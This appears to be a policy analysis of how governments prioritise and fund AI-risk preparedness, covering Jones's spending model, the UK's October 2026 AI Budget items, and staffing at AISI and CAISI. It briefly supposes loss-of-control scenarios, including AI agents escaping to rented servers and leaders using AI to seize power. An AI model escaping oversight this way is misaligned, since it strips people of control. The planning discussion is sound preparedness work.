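- Decisive-only: effectiveness of 3, side effects of at most 2.
- Do-no-harm: effectiveness of at least 2, side effects of 1.
- Load-bearing: effectiveness of at least 2, and no substitute.
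- Worst-case: the same as load-bearing, but counting only scenarios that threaten human existence.

"No-regret" is too strong a name for the first rule, because a capability can pass it with side effects in the middle of the scale. None of the rules takes price into account, except that the lowest side-effect score allows for financial cost.

### What the pilot found

The team's own members rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Institutional mobilization (getting the right public bodies to act) and joint action with other countries ranked at or near the top under most rules. If this result holds, a government could start on both before its ministers agree on how likely each danger is or how much risk to accept.

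The decisive-only rule is the exception. Under it, the ability to cut off a deployed model ranks first, passing in 32% of scenarios (about nine of 28), while institutional mobilization passes in only 4% (about one). Institutional mobilization helps a little in almost every scenario but rarely decides the outcome, whereas the ability to cut off a model helps in fewer scenarios but is more often decisive.

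The agreement among the other rules is weaker evidence than it looks, because they overlap so much. Four of the five rules require an effectiveness of at least 2. Anything that passes do-no-harm also passes no-regret, and anything that passes worst-case also passes load-bearing. The fifth rule, which has a different effectiveness threshold, is the only one that produced a different order. The finding that nearly every crisis needs someone in charge is also unsurprising. Still, Mengesha and colleagues use it to recommend two inexpensive steps, naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking which contacts with AI companies and allied regulators already exist.

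Two other results would matter more if larger studies confirmed them. First, the team estimates the gap between what a scenario requires and what a government could improvise at 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, but only 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyberattacks, where existing institutions can handle part of the response. Second, some loss-of-control scenarios require 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. This makes any ranking of capabilities hard to use, because if a response fails without all 12, a government that buys only the top three still cannot respond.

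A pilot this small can show little more than that the method works mechanically. Any of the 52 capabilities that nobody rated might belong at the top of the list. Two ratings are too few to tell whether independent experts would agree, and the people who gave them had also built the scenarios. The team says it is not strongly committed to the results. A full matrix would need thousands of judgements and would still produce only an order of priority, not amounts to spend.

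The list also needs regular revision. By the team's account, the mid-2000s American scenarios were still shaping the government's list of capabilities long after the threats had changed, an example of the stickiness Karnofsky fears. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) recommends a review every three or six months and plans that remain usable whether AI progress slows, continues or speeds up. That is sensible, but the framework synthesizes other people's reports, and Xavier has not tested it.

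### How the rule changes the order

An invented example with three steps and four scenarios shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Each cell gives a number for effectiveness, then one for side effects.

| Step | Engineered epidemic | Attack on hospital computers | AI agents escape to rented servers | Leaders use AI to seize power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis coordination team | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 1 |
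| Power to shut down a model | 1, 2 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 |
| Reserve vaccine production | 3, 1 | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable |

The shutdown power has the worst side effects in the last column because leaders seizing power could use it against their opponents. Suppose also that only the escape scenario threatens human existence, and that nothing can replace the shutdown power in that scenario. Counting the scenarios in which each step passes gives four different orders.

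| Rule | Coordination team | Shutdown power | Vaccine production |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Decisive-only | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Do-no-harm | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Worst-case | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The coordination team ranks first under two of the rules, last under the decisive-only rule and joint last under the worst-case rule. Ministers should fund it if they want something useful in most futures, but should fund the shutdown power instead if they care only about survival.

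The result also depends on which scenarios the planners include. If they had added two more epidemics with the same ratings, vaccine production would beat the shutdown power by three to two under the decisive-only rule, even though neither the world nor the steps had changed. Leaving the scenarios unweighted therefore still relies on some prediction, because each scenario counts equally and whoever writes the list decides how much each danger counts. Explicit weights would make that choice visible, but the planners would again need likelihoods that nobody has.

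### Jones's estimate of how much to spend

A finance ministry cannot use a matrix of this kind to decide how large the total should be. The Stanford economist Charles Jones tries to work that out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up economic activity worth about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount, but the comparison suggests that economists can treat a risk of death from AI as they would any other.

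In Jones's model, a single decision-maker divides income between consumption and reducing a one-off risk that AI kills everyone. Spending more on reducing the risk means consuming less now but having a better chance of living out the rest of one's life. Jones assumes AI development goes ahead regardless. His baseline inputs follow.

- With no spending, the chance of extinction is 1%, and the danger arrives after ten years.
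- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- An effort costing one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- An average American's remaining life is worth $10 million, roughly the figure US agencies use, or about 180 times yearly consumption per person.
- Future generations count for nothing.

The 1% is low for the field. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

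For small amounts of spending, the best yearly share of GDP is approximately

removable risk × value of remaining life − 1 ÷ (effectiveness × years).

The removable risk is half of 1%, or 0.005. The value of remaining life falls from 180 to about 120 years of consumption, because people will be ten years older when the danger arrives and because Jones discounts the future slightly. The first term is then 0.005 × 120 = 0.6. Subtracting the second term, 1 ÷ (0.5 × 10) = 0.2, leaves 0.4, or 40% of GDP. That is far too large for the approximation to hold. The full equation gives 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Spending that much would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%.

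Jones then changes one input at a time.

| Input | Lower value | Best share of GDP | Higher value | Best share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial risk | 0.5% | 8.3% | 2% | 23.2% |
| Share of risk that spending can remove | 20% | 5.9% | 80% | 20.8% |
| Effectiveness of one year's GDP | 20% | 7.2% | 80% | 12.5% |
| Value of a life | $5 million | 8.3% | $15 million | 20.2% |
| Years until the danger arrives | 5 | 16.9% | 20 | 10.2% |

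The best share in this table falls if spending is more effective, because less money is needed, and also if it is much less effective, because the money achieves little. If the decision-maker also cares about one future generation as large as the present population, the best share rises to 29.5%.

All of these figures are above 5%, but the best share can fall steeply to zero. With the other baseline inputs unchanged, it falls from 7.2% at an effectiveness of 20% to zero at about 15%. It is also zero if the initial risk is below roughly 0.24%, or if spending can remove less than about 12% of the risk. When Jones ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs, but zero in a third of them.

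The result therefore depends heavily on how much and how efficiently spending can reduce the risk, and nobody has measured either. Jones chose wide ranges because he had no data, so the 8.1% is partly a product of those ranges. It is also not quite the answer a government needs, because the decision-maker in each simulation knows the true inputs, whereas a real government has to choose one amount without knowing them.

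Other economists also find that spending is far too low. Using a different model, Growiec and Prettner (2025) conclude in *The Economics of p(doom)* that a planner would give up at least 10% of consumption a year even if the risk were as low as Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, estimates. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without asking what incentives it would have to harm or help them. If it had a strong incentive to help, the initial risk would be smaller, though people could still misuse AI.

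A bigger difficulty for a single government is that Jones's decision-maker pays the whole cost of reducing the risk and receives the whole benefit. The UK produces about 3% of the world's output, and any reduction in extinction risk would benefit everyone. If the 50% effectiveness refers to a year of world GDP, and the British government counts only British lives, the best amount for the UK to spend acting alone is zero, even with every other input at its baseline. This is a reason to share the work with other countries and to look for projects that do far more per pound than Jones's average. A small, well-chosen programme may well do so when hardly anyone is working on the problem. The model strongly supports spending more than governments do now, but a British official can't use it to justify a particular budget.

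### The UK Budget of October 2026

The UK's autumn Budget shows what a government that takes these dangers seriously spent. HM Treasury published most of the AI items on 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Professional Security (2026) reported one more security item from the Budget itself, a £40 million National Agentic Security Unit to deal with rogue AI agents.

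| Item | Amount | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | New programme, with £100m for a laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats |
| AI Security Institute (AISI) | £120m | Addition to existing funding |
| Centre to find weaknesses in important computer systems | £70m | New centre |
| National Cyber Shield, which uses AI agents for defence | £60m | First phase of an existing plan |
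| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | New unit |
| Sovereign AI, which backs British AI companies | £140m | Addition to existing funding |
| Chip design academy | £18m | New academy |
| Use of AI in the economy and public services, and research on its effects | £128m | Mixture of new and existing programmes |

The first five items come to £455 million and the whole table to about £740 million. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the industry body techUK, gives lower totals, with just over £415 million for security, because it leaves out the unit for rogue agents.

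Adding up the announcements can easily count the same money twice. Professional Security also reports £154 million to strengthen cyber defences, which probably includes the £130 million cost of the Cyber Shield and the new centre. The Cyber Shield's £60 million includes a £25 million fund for British security companies. Some figures also changed in the days around the Budget. HM Treasury put the funding for buying research and development from British AI companies at £60 million, but techUK later put it at £80 million, which brought the total for Sovereign AI to £140 million.

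It is harder to establish how much of this money is new. ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre had already announced the Cyber Shield in May. AISI's £120 million is on top of the £240 million that Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported from the 2025 Spending Review, but even an "additional" sum can come out of another programme in the same department. techUK regards the security and cyber money as new but says that the government repackaged existing money for quantum technology. It had lobbied for more AISI funding and so had reason to be pleased, though it criticizes other parts of the package. Most of the amounts also came without a time period, which matters because £120 million would transform a small institute if spent in one year but do much less if spread over four.

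The biosecurity laboratory will also receive up to £200 million in credits for AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The credits cost the taxpayer nothing, but their £200 million value is based on prices that the companies set. They also make a public laboratory dependent on two companies whose models another public body, AISI, is supposed to test impartially.

Even if the government spent the whole £455 million in one year, that would be about 0.015% of the UK's GDP of roughly £3 trillion. In most of his cases, Jones considers it justified to spend 1% of GDP, or about £30 billion a year. The UK could not spend that much well at short notice, because there are too few people to hire and projects to fund. But the gap is too large for doubts about Jones's inputs to explain all of it, unless one believes that spending does little to reduce the risk or that the UK should leave the problem to others.

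The division of the money is also open to question. Biosecurity, the Cyber Shield and the new centre receive £295 million, nearly two-thirds of the security total. They address the two dangers for which Mengesha and colleagues found existing institutions most useful. The unit for rogue agents receives £40 million. AISI's share may help with several dangers, but no item in the package specifically addresses concentration of power. A 13-capability pilot is too weak to show that this division is wrong, and biological and cyber defences would be useful even if AI progress stalls.

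Recent events may have influenced the choice. On 22 October, companies and governments shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to 'let rip' with AI* reports that thirty-two British government services went offline for a time. Mengesha and colleagues warn that governments tend to react to whichever risk is most prominent. The cyber money fits that pattern only partly, because the Cyber Shield was already months old on 22 October.

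### Paying to make AI more capable

The same Budget also pays for developing AI. The £140 million for Sovereign AI and the £18 million for chip design together exceed the increase for AISI. The Sovereign AI fund buys shares in British AI companies to help them grow, and will now expand into robotics and autonomous systems. DSIT, the science and technology department, set up the unit that runs the fund in November 2025 with up to £500 million, about twice what AISI received in the 2025 Spending Review. The then Chancellor said in *Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit* that by June 2026 the unit had made three equity investments and given six companies access to computing power. The government is also expanding its public supply of AI computing power twentyfold.

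Karnofsky counted any increase in government research on making AI more capable as premature action, and some of this spending fits that description. HM Treasury's defence, which is close to the competition frame, is that a country with its own chips and AI companies depends less on foreign technology and has more control over how it uses AI. A government with no AI industry may also find it harder to recruit experts or to be heard in international negotiations.

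The effect on the world's most advanced models is probably small. techUK calls the Sovereign AI money modest by global standards, and a £60 million fund spread over several companies will not pay for training a leading model. Not all of the spending is on capabilities. The scheme for buying research covers AI security and assurance as well as healthcare, and both safety researchers and commercial developers can use public computing power.

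Owning shares in AI companies may matter more than the amount of money involved. If the danger turns out to be serious, the UK may want to impose strict rules on AI companies, and by then it may own shares in several of them. The rules would reduce the value of those shares and threaten jobs that ministers had promised. DSIT oversees both the institute that tests AI models and the unit that invests in AI companies, so the conflict would arise within one department.

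## Hiring and keeping technical staff

The extra £120 million for AISI in the UK Budget will achieve little unless the institute can find people who know how to test advanced AI models. Such people are scarce, and AI companies can easily outbid a government for them. Some of the work also requires a security clearance, which may be open only to candidates who have lived in the country for ten years. A government building such a team should decide what skills it needs before deciding how to hire and pay people, or it may spend a lot on the wrong ones.

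### Deciding what the staff must be able to do

AISI's American counterpart is a centre in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and is now CAISSI. President Trump's AI Action Plan gave it seventeen tasks, and in December 2025 it was looking for people to carry them out. The tasks include attacking AI agents to find their weaknesses, comparing American and foreign models, and drafting voluntary standards. The centre therefore wanted software engineers, cyber experts, structural biologists, and researchers who can tell whether a test measures what it is supposed to.

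*Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, an August 2026 job advertisement from the AI Security Institute (AISI), shows why a technical team needs more than one kind of expert. The researcher will study AI models that design proteins and other molecules, and must judge whether designs that score well on a computer would work in a laboratory, using published experiments or help from outside laboratories. A virologist who can't program could not run the models, and a machine-learning engineer who knows no biology could easily miss a design that would fail. The researcher must also be able to explain the results, and how uncertain they are, to senior officials. Few people can do all of this, so AISI puts virologists, engineers, behavioural scientists and policy specialists in the same team.

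The right mix of staff also depends on the organization's legal powers. AISI and CAISI test models with the companies' permission and then give advice. The European AI Office enforces binding rules, and companies' lawyers may challenge its findings, so it needs investigators and lawyers as well as testers. An American agency with the power to block a model's release would need them too.

### Choosing a legal route

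Normal government recruitment is slow, and its rules for comparing candidates do not suit a field this new. US agencies with a severe shortage of candidates can bypass some of these rules by using direct-hire authority. CAISI used it when advertising for people to assess advanced models, so it did not have to rate and rank applicants or give preference to military veterans. Candidates needed a year of relevant experience at the right level, but no degree. The job was still classified as IT work, so even machine-learning researchers had to show "customer service" experience in a CV of no more than two pages.

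The terms of that job could put good candidates off. The appointment may be extended for up to four years without a new competition, and a recruit may have to serve a one-year trial. The job ends after the trial unless the recruit receives written certification that keeping them "advances the public interest". This lets the agency remove a poor recruit quickly, but it is a considerable risk for someone leaving a secure, better-paid job. It could also make a tester reluctant to report results that senior officials will dislike.

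AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, according to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page. Non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules. The institute also borrows staff from other employers on secondment. CAISI has similar arrangements for guest researchers and works with non-profits. Borrowing specialists is usually quicker than employing them, but they take their knowledge with them when they leave, and they may still feel loyal to the organization that lent them. A Senate bill from February 2026 would widen the government's power to hire AI experts and require audits of temporary fellows, as MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* reports.

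Every hiring route requires someone who can recognize a good candidate. AISI gives candidates a take-home exercise, which they then discuss with a specialist on its staff. A government making its first hires has no such specialist, so it should borrow one from a university or an allied country's institute before it starts interviewing. A poor first hire can do lasting damage because that person will help choose later hires.

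### Setting pay

AISI pays its technical staff a civil-service salary and adds an allowance that can nearly double it. This puts the jobs outside the standard pay framework for the government's digital specialists. Its August 2026 job advertisement lists five levels.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total pay | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | about £11,500 |
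| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | about £13,700 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | about £17,900 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | about £21,600 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | about £21,600 |

The allowance lets AISI pay specialists more without raising salaries for everyone else in the same civil-service grade. Its weakness is that AISI's pension contribution, a generous 28.97%, applies only to base salary. On the full £145,000 it would be about £42,000, nearly twice the contribution a Level 7 researcher gets now.

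AISI's top pay package has not risen since at least April 2025, when an advertisement copied on Jobijoba, *Societal Resilience Data Scientist / Research Scientist*, offered up to £145,000. The base salary at that level has since risen by £5,835, but the allowance has fallen by the same amount. Researchers at that level therefore get a slightly larger pension but no rise in total pay, and inflation has reduced what £145,000 will buy.

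AISI still pays well by the standards of British public research. In June 2026 The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, advertised a two-year post at £45,505 to £51,465 that required eligibility for the same high-level vetting as AISI's biology job. AISI's lowest package is about a quarter above the top of that range. AISI has a harder time competing with AI companies. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told Congress in July 2026 that experts in testing models could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

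A government is unlikely to win the competition for technical staff on pay, so it has to offer something else. AISI advertises direct contact with the prime minister's office, no pressure to ship products and the chance to publish. CAISI has an office in San Francisco, so researchers who already live there can join without moving. Outsiders can't easily judge how well these attractions work, but an institute can find out by recording why people turn down its offers. If most of them cite pay, a higher pay ceiling would help, but it would do little about candidates who give up because vetting takes too long.

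### What each budget would pay for

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *About* page lists its funding as £66 million a year. CAISI, its US counterpart, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the previous two years. At about $1.30 to the pound, AISI's funding is more than eight times as large, although most of the leading AI companies are American.

The number of people this money could employ depends on the full cost of each one. Someone in the middle of AISI's Level 5 earns £110,000, and the pension contribution and employer's national insurance add about £34,000. Office space, equipment, vetting and management might bring the total to £200,000 a year. The US equivalent might be $300,000, since technology salaries are higher there. Both totals are rough assumptions. The last column of the table allows for a budget that also has to pay for computing, research grants and administrative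 staff.

| Budget | Amount per year | Specialists if all of it pays for them | Specialists if half of it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI before the October 2026 Budget | £66m | 330 | 165 |
| AISI if the extra £120m lasts four years | £96m | 480 | 240 |
| CAISI in fiscal 2026 | $10m | 33 | 17 |
| H.R. 9363 as the committee passed it | $20m | 67 | 33 |
| The bill's sponsor's estimate of what is needed | $100m | 333 | 167 |

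DSIT reported in July 2026 that AISI had just over 100 technical staff. On these assumptions they cost about £20 million, less than a third of the institute's budget. This suggests that the total budget is not the only thing limiting the number of specialists, although the rest has to cover policy and operations staff, grants and tests, so AISI may have no money to spare. AISI may also be struggling to find good enough people who will work for what it can pay.

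If CAISI spends half of $10 million on specialists, it can afford only one for each of its seventeen tasks. Its team could be larger, because other organisations may pay its guest researchers and staff on loan, but it would have less control over how long those people stay.

### The bill to fund the American centre

The US centre has never had a formal basis in law. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363), which Representative Jay Obernolte and four colleagues introduced on 18 June 2026, would provide one. It would also rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. According to Modern Action, which tracks legislation, testing would be voluntary for companies, and the centre could not regulate them.

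The House science committee approved Obernolte's bill unanimously a week later. He thought its budget was "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). He also withdrew an amendment that would have removed a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. The committee's chairman and its senior Democrat both wanted more than $20 million, so partisan disagreement does not explain the low figure. The cap could matter as much as the budget, since more money would be of limited use if the law prevented the centre from hiring more of the people it needs most.

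Obernolte had some reason to be unsure, because there is no staffing plan for the $100 million. He and Representative Lori Trahan published a wider draft the same month that would authorize $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. A better estimate would start with how many models the centre must test each year and how many people each test takes.

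Even if H.R. 9363 passes, the centre will not automatically receive the money. The bill would authorize the spending, but Congress would still have to appropriate the funds each year, as the bill tracker PRIA points out. *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), a note from the law firm Akin, says most agencies were running on roughly their fiscal 2026 budgets until 11 December. As of early August, the last action Modern Action had recorded on the bill was the committee's vote. If the House and Senate do not both pass the bill before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

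PRIA also notes that the section establishing the centre would expire five years after the bill became law. Dickinson and Frazier recommend this kind of sunset clause, but an employer that may close in five years is less attractive to someone with a permanent job elsewhere. Congress could reduce that problem by deciding whether to renew the section a year or two before it expires.

### Clearing people for secret work

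Some tests involve intelligence about hostile states or details of how to make a weapon, so the people who run them need security clearance. A recruit for AISI's biology job must obtain SC clearance, which covers secret material, before starting. The recruit must also go through Developed Vetting (DV), a deeper check for the most sensitive work. Someone who does not obtain or keep the required clearance can lose the job.

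These rules conflict with the policy of hiring from anywhere. DV usually requires about ten years of residence in the UK, so AISI can sponsor a visa for a leading researcher from abroad but probably cannot give that person its most sensitive work for years. The advice to candidates is also inconsistent. The biology advertisement says applicants for SC should normally have lived in the UK for five years, but the careers page says the usual requirement is two or more. Someone with three years of residence who read only the advertisement might reasonably decide not to apply.

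An institute can limit the damage from slow security clearances by requiring clearance only for work that needs it. Much of the work on testing methods or published models involves no secrets, so new staff can do it while their checks are being completed. Managers should count cleared specialists separately, because a team of 100 may have very few people who are allowed to read an intelligence report when a crisis begins.

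### Computing power and access to models

Without computers and models to test, government specialists can do little that a university could not do for less money. AISI has priority access to British public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. It also tests leading models before release, and DSIT reports that AISI has access agreements with the major developers. Access to unreleased models also helps with recruitment, because few researchers outside the companies get to work with them.

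Both AISI and CAISI depend on the companies' cooperation for this access. A company might withdraw it, or delay it until there is too little time for a proper test. This gives the institutes a reason to be careful about publishing anything that embarrasses a company, even if nobody threatens them. Managers should track how many days testers get before each release, whether they can test a version without its safeguards, and how often a company asks them to change a report. If access gets worse from one model to the next, hiring more testers won't fix it. The government would need a legal right to test. The European Union has partly created such a right by making its rules for general-purpose models binding.

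### How long it takes to build a team

In 2023 the UK government's Frontier AI Taskforce, from which AISI grew, had 14 researchers, according to a ministerial answer recorded by Parallel Parliament. By March 2026 AISI had just over 100 technical staff, a net gain of a little over 30 a year. AISI was new, had strong political support and was exempt from normal pay rules, so other governments should probably not expect to grow their technical staff much faster.

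That rate makes some American plans look optimistic. The SAFE AI Act would allow 18 months to prepare for most of its provisions, enough time to hire about 50 people at AISI's rate. If CAISI had 33 specialists and received enough money for 333, filling the jobs at that rate would take about nine years. The US might hire faster because it has many more AI researchers. But a legislature that waits for an emergency to provide the money should expect a delay before the staff are hired.

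Rebuilding a team after cuts is slow too. CISA, the agency that protects US government networks and helps defend critical infrastructure, lost about a third of its staff after President Trump took office in January 2025. In November 2026 it still had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than when he took office, according to congressional hearing figures reported by MeriTalk. By then the White House had waived the agency's hiring limits, and CISA had added more than 200 people in essential jobs and expected to hire more than 400 others in the following months.

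Even if all 400 arrive, CISA will be smaller than it was, by about 600 people if the hearing's figure already counted the first 200 recruits and by about 400 if it did not. More people may also leave in the meantime. The administration said it wanted a smaller, more focused agency, so it may not intend to replace everyone. The loss is greater than the headcount suggests, because a new recruit does not know which engineer at a power company to call at night, and the person who did may now work somewhere else.

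The federal personnel office created the US Tech Force to bring private-sector engineers into government, and the White House said in November 2026 that the Tech Force had hired nearly 500 in less than a year. That is many times AISI's rate, which suggests that a large government can recruit quickly if it makes hiring a priority. But most engineers cannot test an advanced AI model for dangerous abilities, so the Tech Force's hiring rate is weak evidence of how quickly the US could staff a centre like CAISI.

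An earlier campaign to hire AI specialists across the federal government began under President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Karnofsky worried that government programmes would outlast the reasons for them. For technical staff, the risk that programmes end too early seems at least as serious, because a new administration can lose within months the teams its predecessor spent years building.

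### Keeping the staff

AISI's leadership changed a great deal in 2026. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, had replaced Oliver Ilott as the institute's head. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August, and Henry de Zoete, a technology founder and government adviser who had helped set up AISI, became director, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Geoffrey Irving was AISI's chief scientist in June, but by 23 November the institute listed him as its former chief scientist.

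On 21 July the government announced that it would abolish DSIT, AISI's parent department (MLex, *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry*, 2026). A week earlier, DSIT had published an annual report describing AISI as the world's leading government body for AI safety research. AISI is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. DSIT therefore no longer oversees both AISI and the government's investments in AI companies, which removes the simplest version of that conflict of interest. The separation may not be complete, because the minister for AI has posts in both the Cabinet Office and the business and science department.

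The changes seem to have made the institute less responsive for a while. In September, the chair of the House of Commons business committee complained that AISI had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting, which the committee needed to finish an inquiry into AI and jobs. The institute then offered a date when the committee's members were away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). One badly handled request does not prove a wider failure, and the delay spanned both the reorganization and the arrival of a new director. But governments employ these specialists partly to answer decision-makers' questions, so the delay is a warning sign that staffing figures would not show.

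On 23 November, a month after the extra £120 million, AISI's careers page listed no open technical jobs. The institute might have filled its posts or still have been planning the next round of hiring. It might also have been unable to recruit until the Cabinet Office settled its budget. Anyone responsible for AISI should know which of these is true, and a few regular figures would help:

- how many technical posts are vacant, and how long each has been empty
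- the time from advertisement to first day at work, with the wait for clearance counted separately
- the share of specialists who leave each year, and whether they go to AI companies, non-profits or other parts of government
- how many leave within two years, before the institute has had much benefit from training them

Some turnover is healthy. A researcher who returns to an AI company after three years may bring a better understanding of public safety, and the replacement will have newer technical knowledge. Turnover becomes dangerous when whole teams leave together, or when only one person understands an important test. Written methods and shared software reduce this risk. AISI publishes many of its tools, including Inspect, a platform for running tests on AI models, so a new employee may already know how to use them.

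### Staff who come from AI companies

The people best able to test an advanced model have often helped to build one. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, previously led the governance team at OpenAI. In September 2026 the government appointed her vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Several other senior figures at AISI have worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The institute tests models from the leading companies, so some of its leaders are likely to oversee judgements about a former employer.

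Technical staff hired from AI companies are not necessarily biased. They may be harder to fool and may have left because of doubts about the company's safety. The more tangible problem is that early employees often own shares or options that could lose value after a damaging test result. CAISI requires its technical staff to file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and every year after. Ethics officials can then see a conflict of interest and act on it, although outsiders have to trust that they do.

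Disclosure does less to address the jobs people take after leaving government. Kratsios wants CAISI to attract talented people for "tours of duty", short periods of government service. That is probably realistic given the difference in pay, but it means that many testers will expect to work later for the companies whose models they are testing. This gives them a reason to play down a model's poor results, and others may not notice.

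Banning staff from joining a company for a year or two after testing its models would protect the tests from conflicts of interest. But many good candidates would refuse the job, since only a few companies build the most advanced models. A narrower rule would keep staff away from tests of a former employer's models and require them to sell any shares in companies they assess. They would also have to tell their manager as soon as they begin talking to a company about a job, and then stop working on its models. This would protect the tests less reliably than a ban, but an institute with 100 specialists could follow it without losing most of its recruits. An institute with 17 might have nobody left who can do a test after taking two people off it.

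### Whether specialists have improved decisions

By spring 2026 AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models and published a report on trends in AI. That is a lot of work for an organization that began with 14 researchers, but it does not show that any decision improved. A minister came closer to showing this in March, when he told Parliament that AISI's testing had found a large number of vulnerabilities in companies' models (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The public is safer if the companies fixed them. AISI also says that its access lets it support companies' decisions about safety. Both claims come from the government that funds the institute, and neither is tied to a release that a company delayed or a policy that ministers changed.

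According to Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told a minister that the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) analysis of models before release had not stopped Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing more than three million sexualized images. She asked whether it was time to review the UK's voluntary approach. The minister replied that some of the images were already illegal and that further policy was under discussion. The case is better evidence about AISI's powers than about its staff, because AISI concentrates on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons and cannot block a release even when its specialists find a problem.

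The strongest evidence that capable staff matter comes from the European Union, where member states were late in setting up the authorities that enforce the AI Act. If those authorities had been ready on time, the EU could still have chosen to postpone parts of the Act, but it would have had less need to. A shortage of staff can therefore narrow a government's choices, and this is easier to demonstrate than the value of advice from a well-staffed institute.

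AISI could collect better evidence on whether its advice changes decisions. Before its specialists report on a model, officials and the company could write down what they intend to do, and afterwards record what they did and why. Much of that record would have to stay secret, but a parliamentary committee with the right clearance could read it and judge whether the advice had any effect.

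## Filling decision-making posts and calling in outside experts in an emergency

Suppose testers report that an AI model broke into a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. If an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, and each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is about 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰). An official who reads the test result as "it usually fails" may see no reason to worry. A good tester can explain the risk in a minute, but this helps only if somebody with authority hears the explanation, understands it and can act on it.

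A government therefore needs people who understand AI to work in the offices that make decisions as well as in the body that tests models. It also needs a quick way to bring in outside experts, since no permanent staff can cover every kind of emergency.

### Which posts matter

The head of the testing body chooses which dangers to test for, what to publish and when to take a bad result to a minister. National security staff influence which warnings reach the head of government. Budget officials can end a testing programme quietly by refusing to pay for its computing. Legislators' aides draft bills and explain them to the members who vote on them.

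Job titles are a poor guide to who has influence. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices, covers the executive order on AI and cybersecurity that President Trump issued in June 2026. The Office of the National Cyber Director, with only a few dozen staff, reportedly led much of the drafting, while the National Security Council's cyber staff had no central role. The order gave the Treasury a leading part in two new programmes, although the department had done very little on AI six months earlier. The order also lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

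A government can identify its important decision-making posts by tracing who wrote the first draft of a recent decision, who could have stopped it and who controlled the money. If none of those people could understand an AI test report, hiring or training should start with those posts.

Elections can undo this work in legislatures. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control of the committees on 3 January 2027, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Some aides who learned about AI by working on that year's bills may leave just as the new majority decides whether to reintroduce them.

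### Getting people into those posts

Presidents and ministers appoint people to the most senior posts. Appointment is the quickest way to gain real authority, but it is insecure because the president or minister can often dismiss an appointee just as quickly. Secondments and fellowships bring in people with recent technical experience, but they usually advise decision-makers rather than make decisions themselves.

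Horizon launched an AI Rapid Response Fellowship in June to place experienced technical and policy people in federal offices faster than usual. Horizon argues that one more expert can noticeably increase what an office can do, because some agencies with important tasks under the directives have at most a handful of full-time AI staff. This is plausible, though Horizon was recruiting for its own programme when it said so. An office that takes a fellow should know who pays the fellow's salary and plan for the end of the fellowship.

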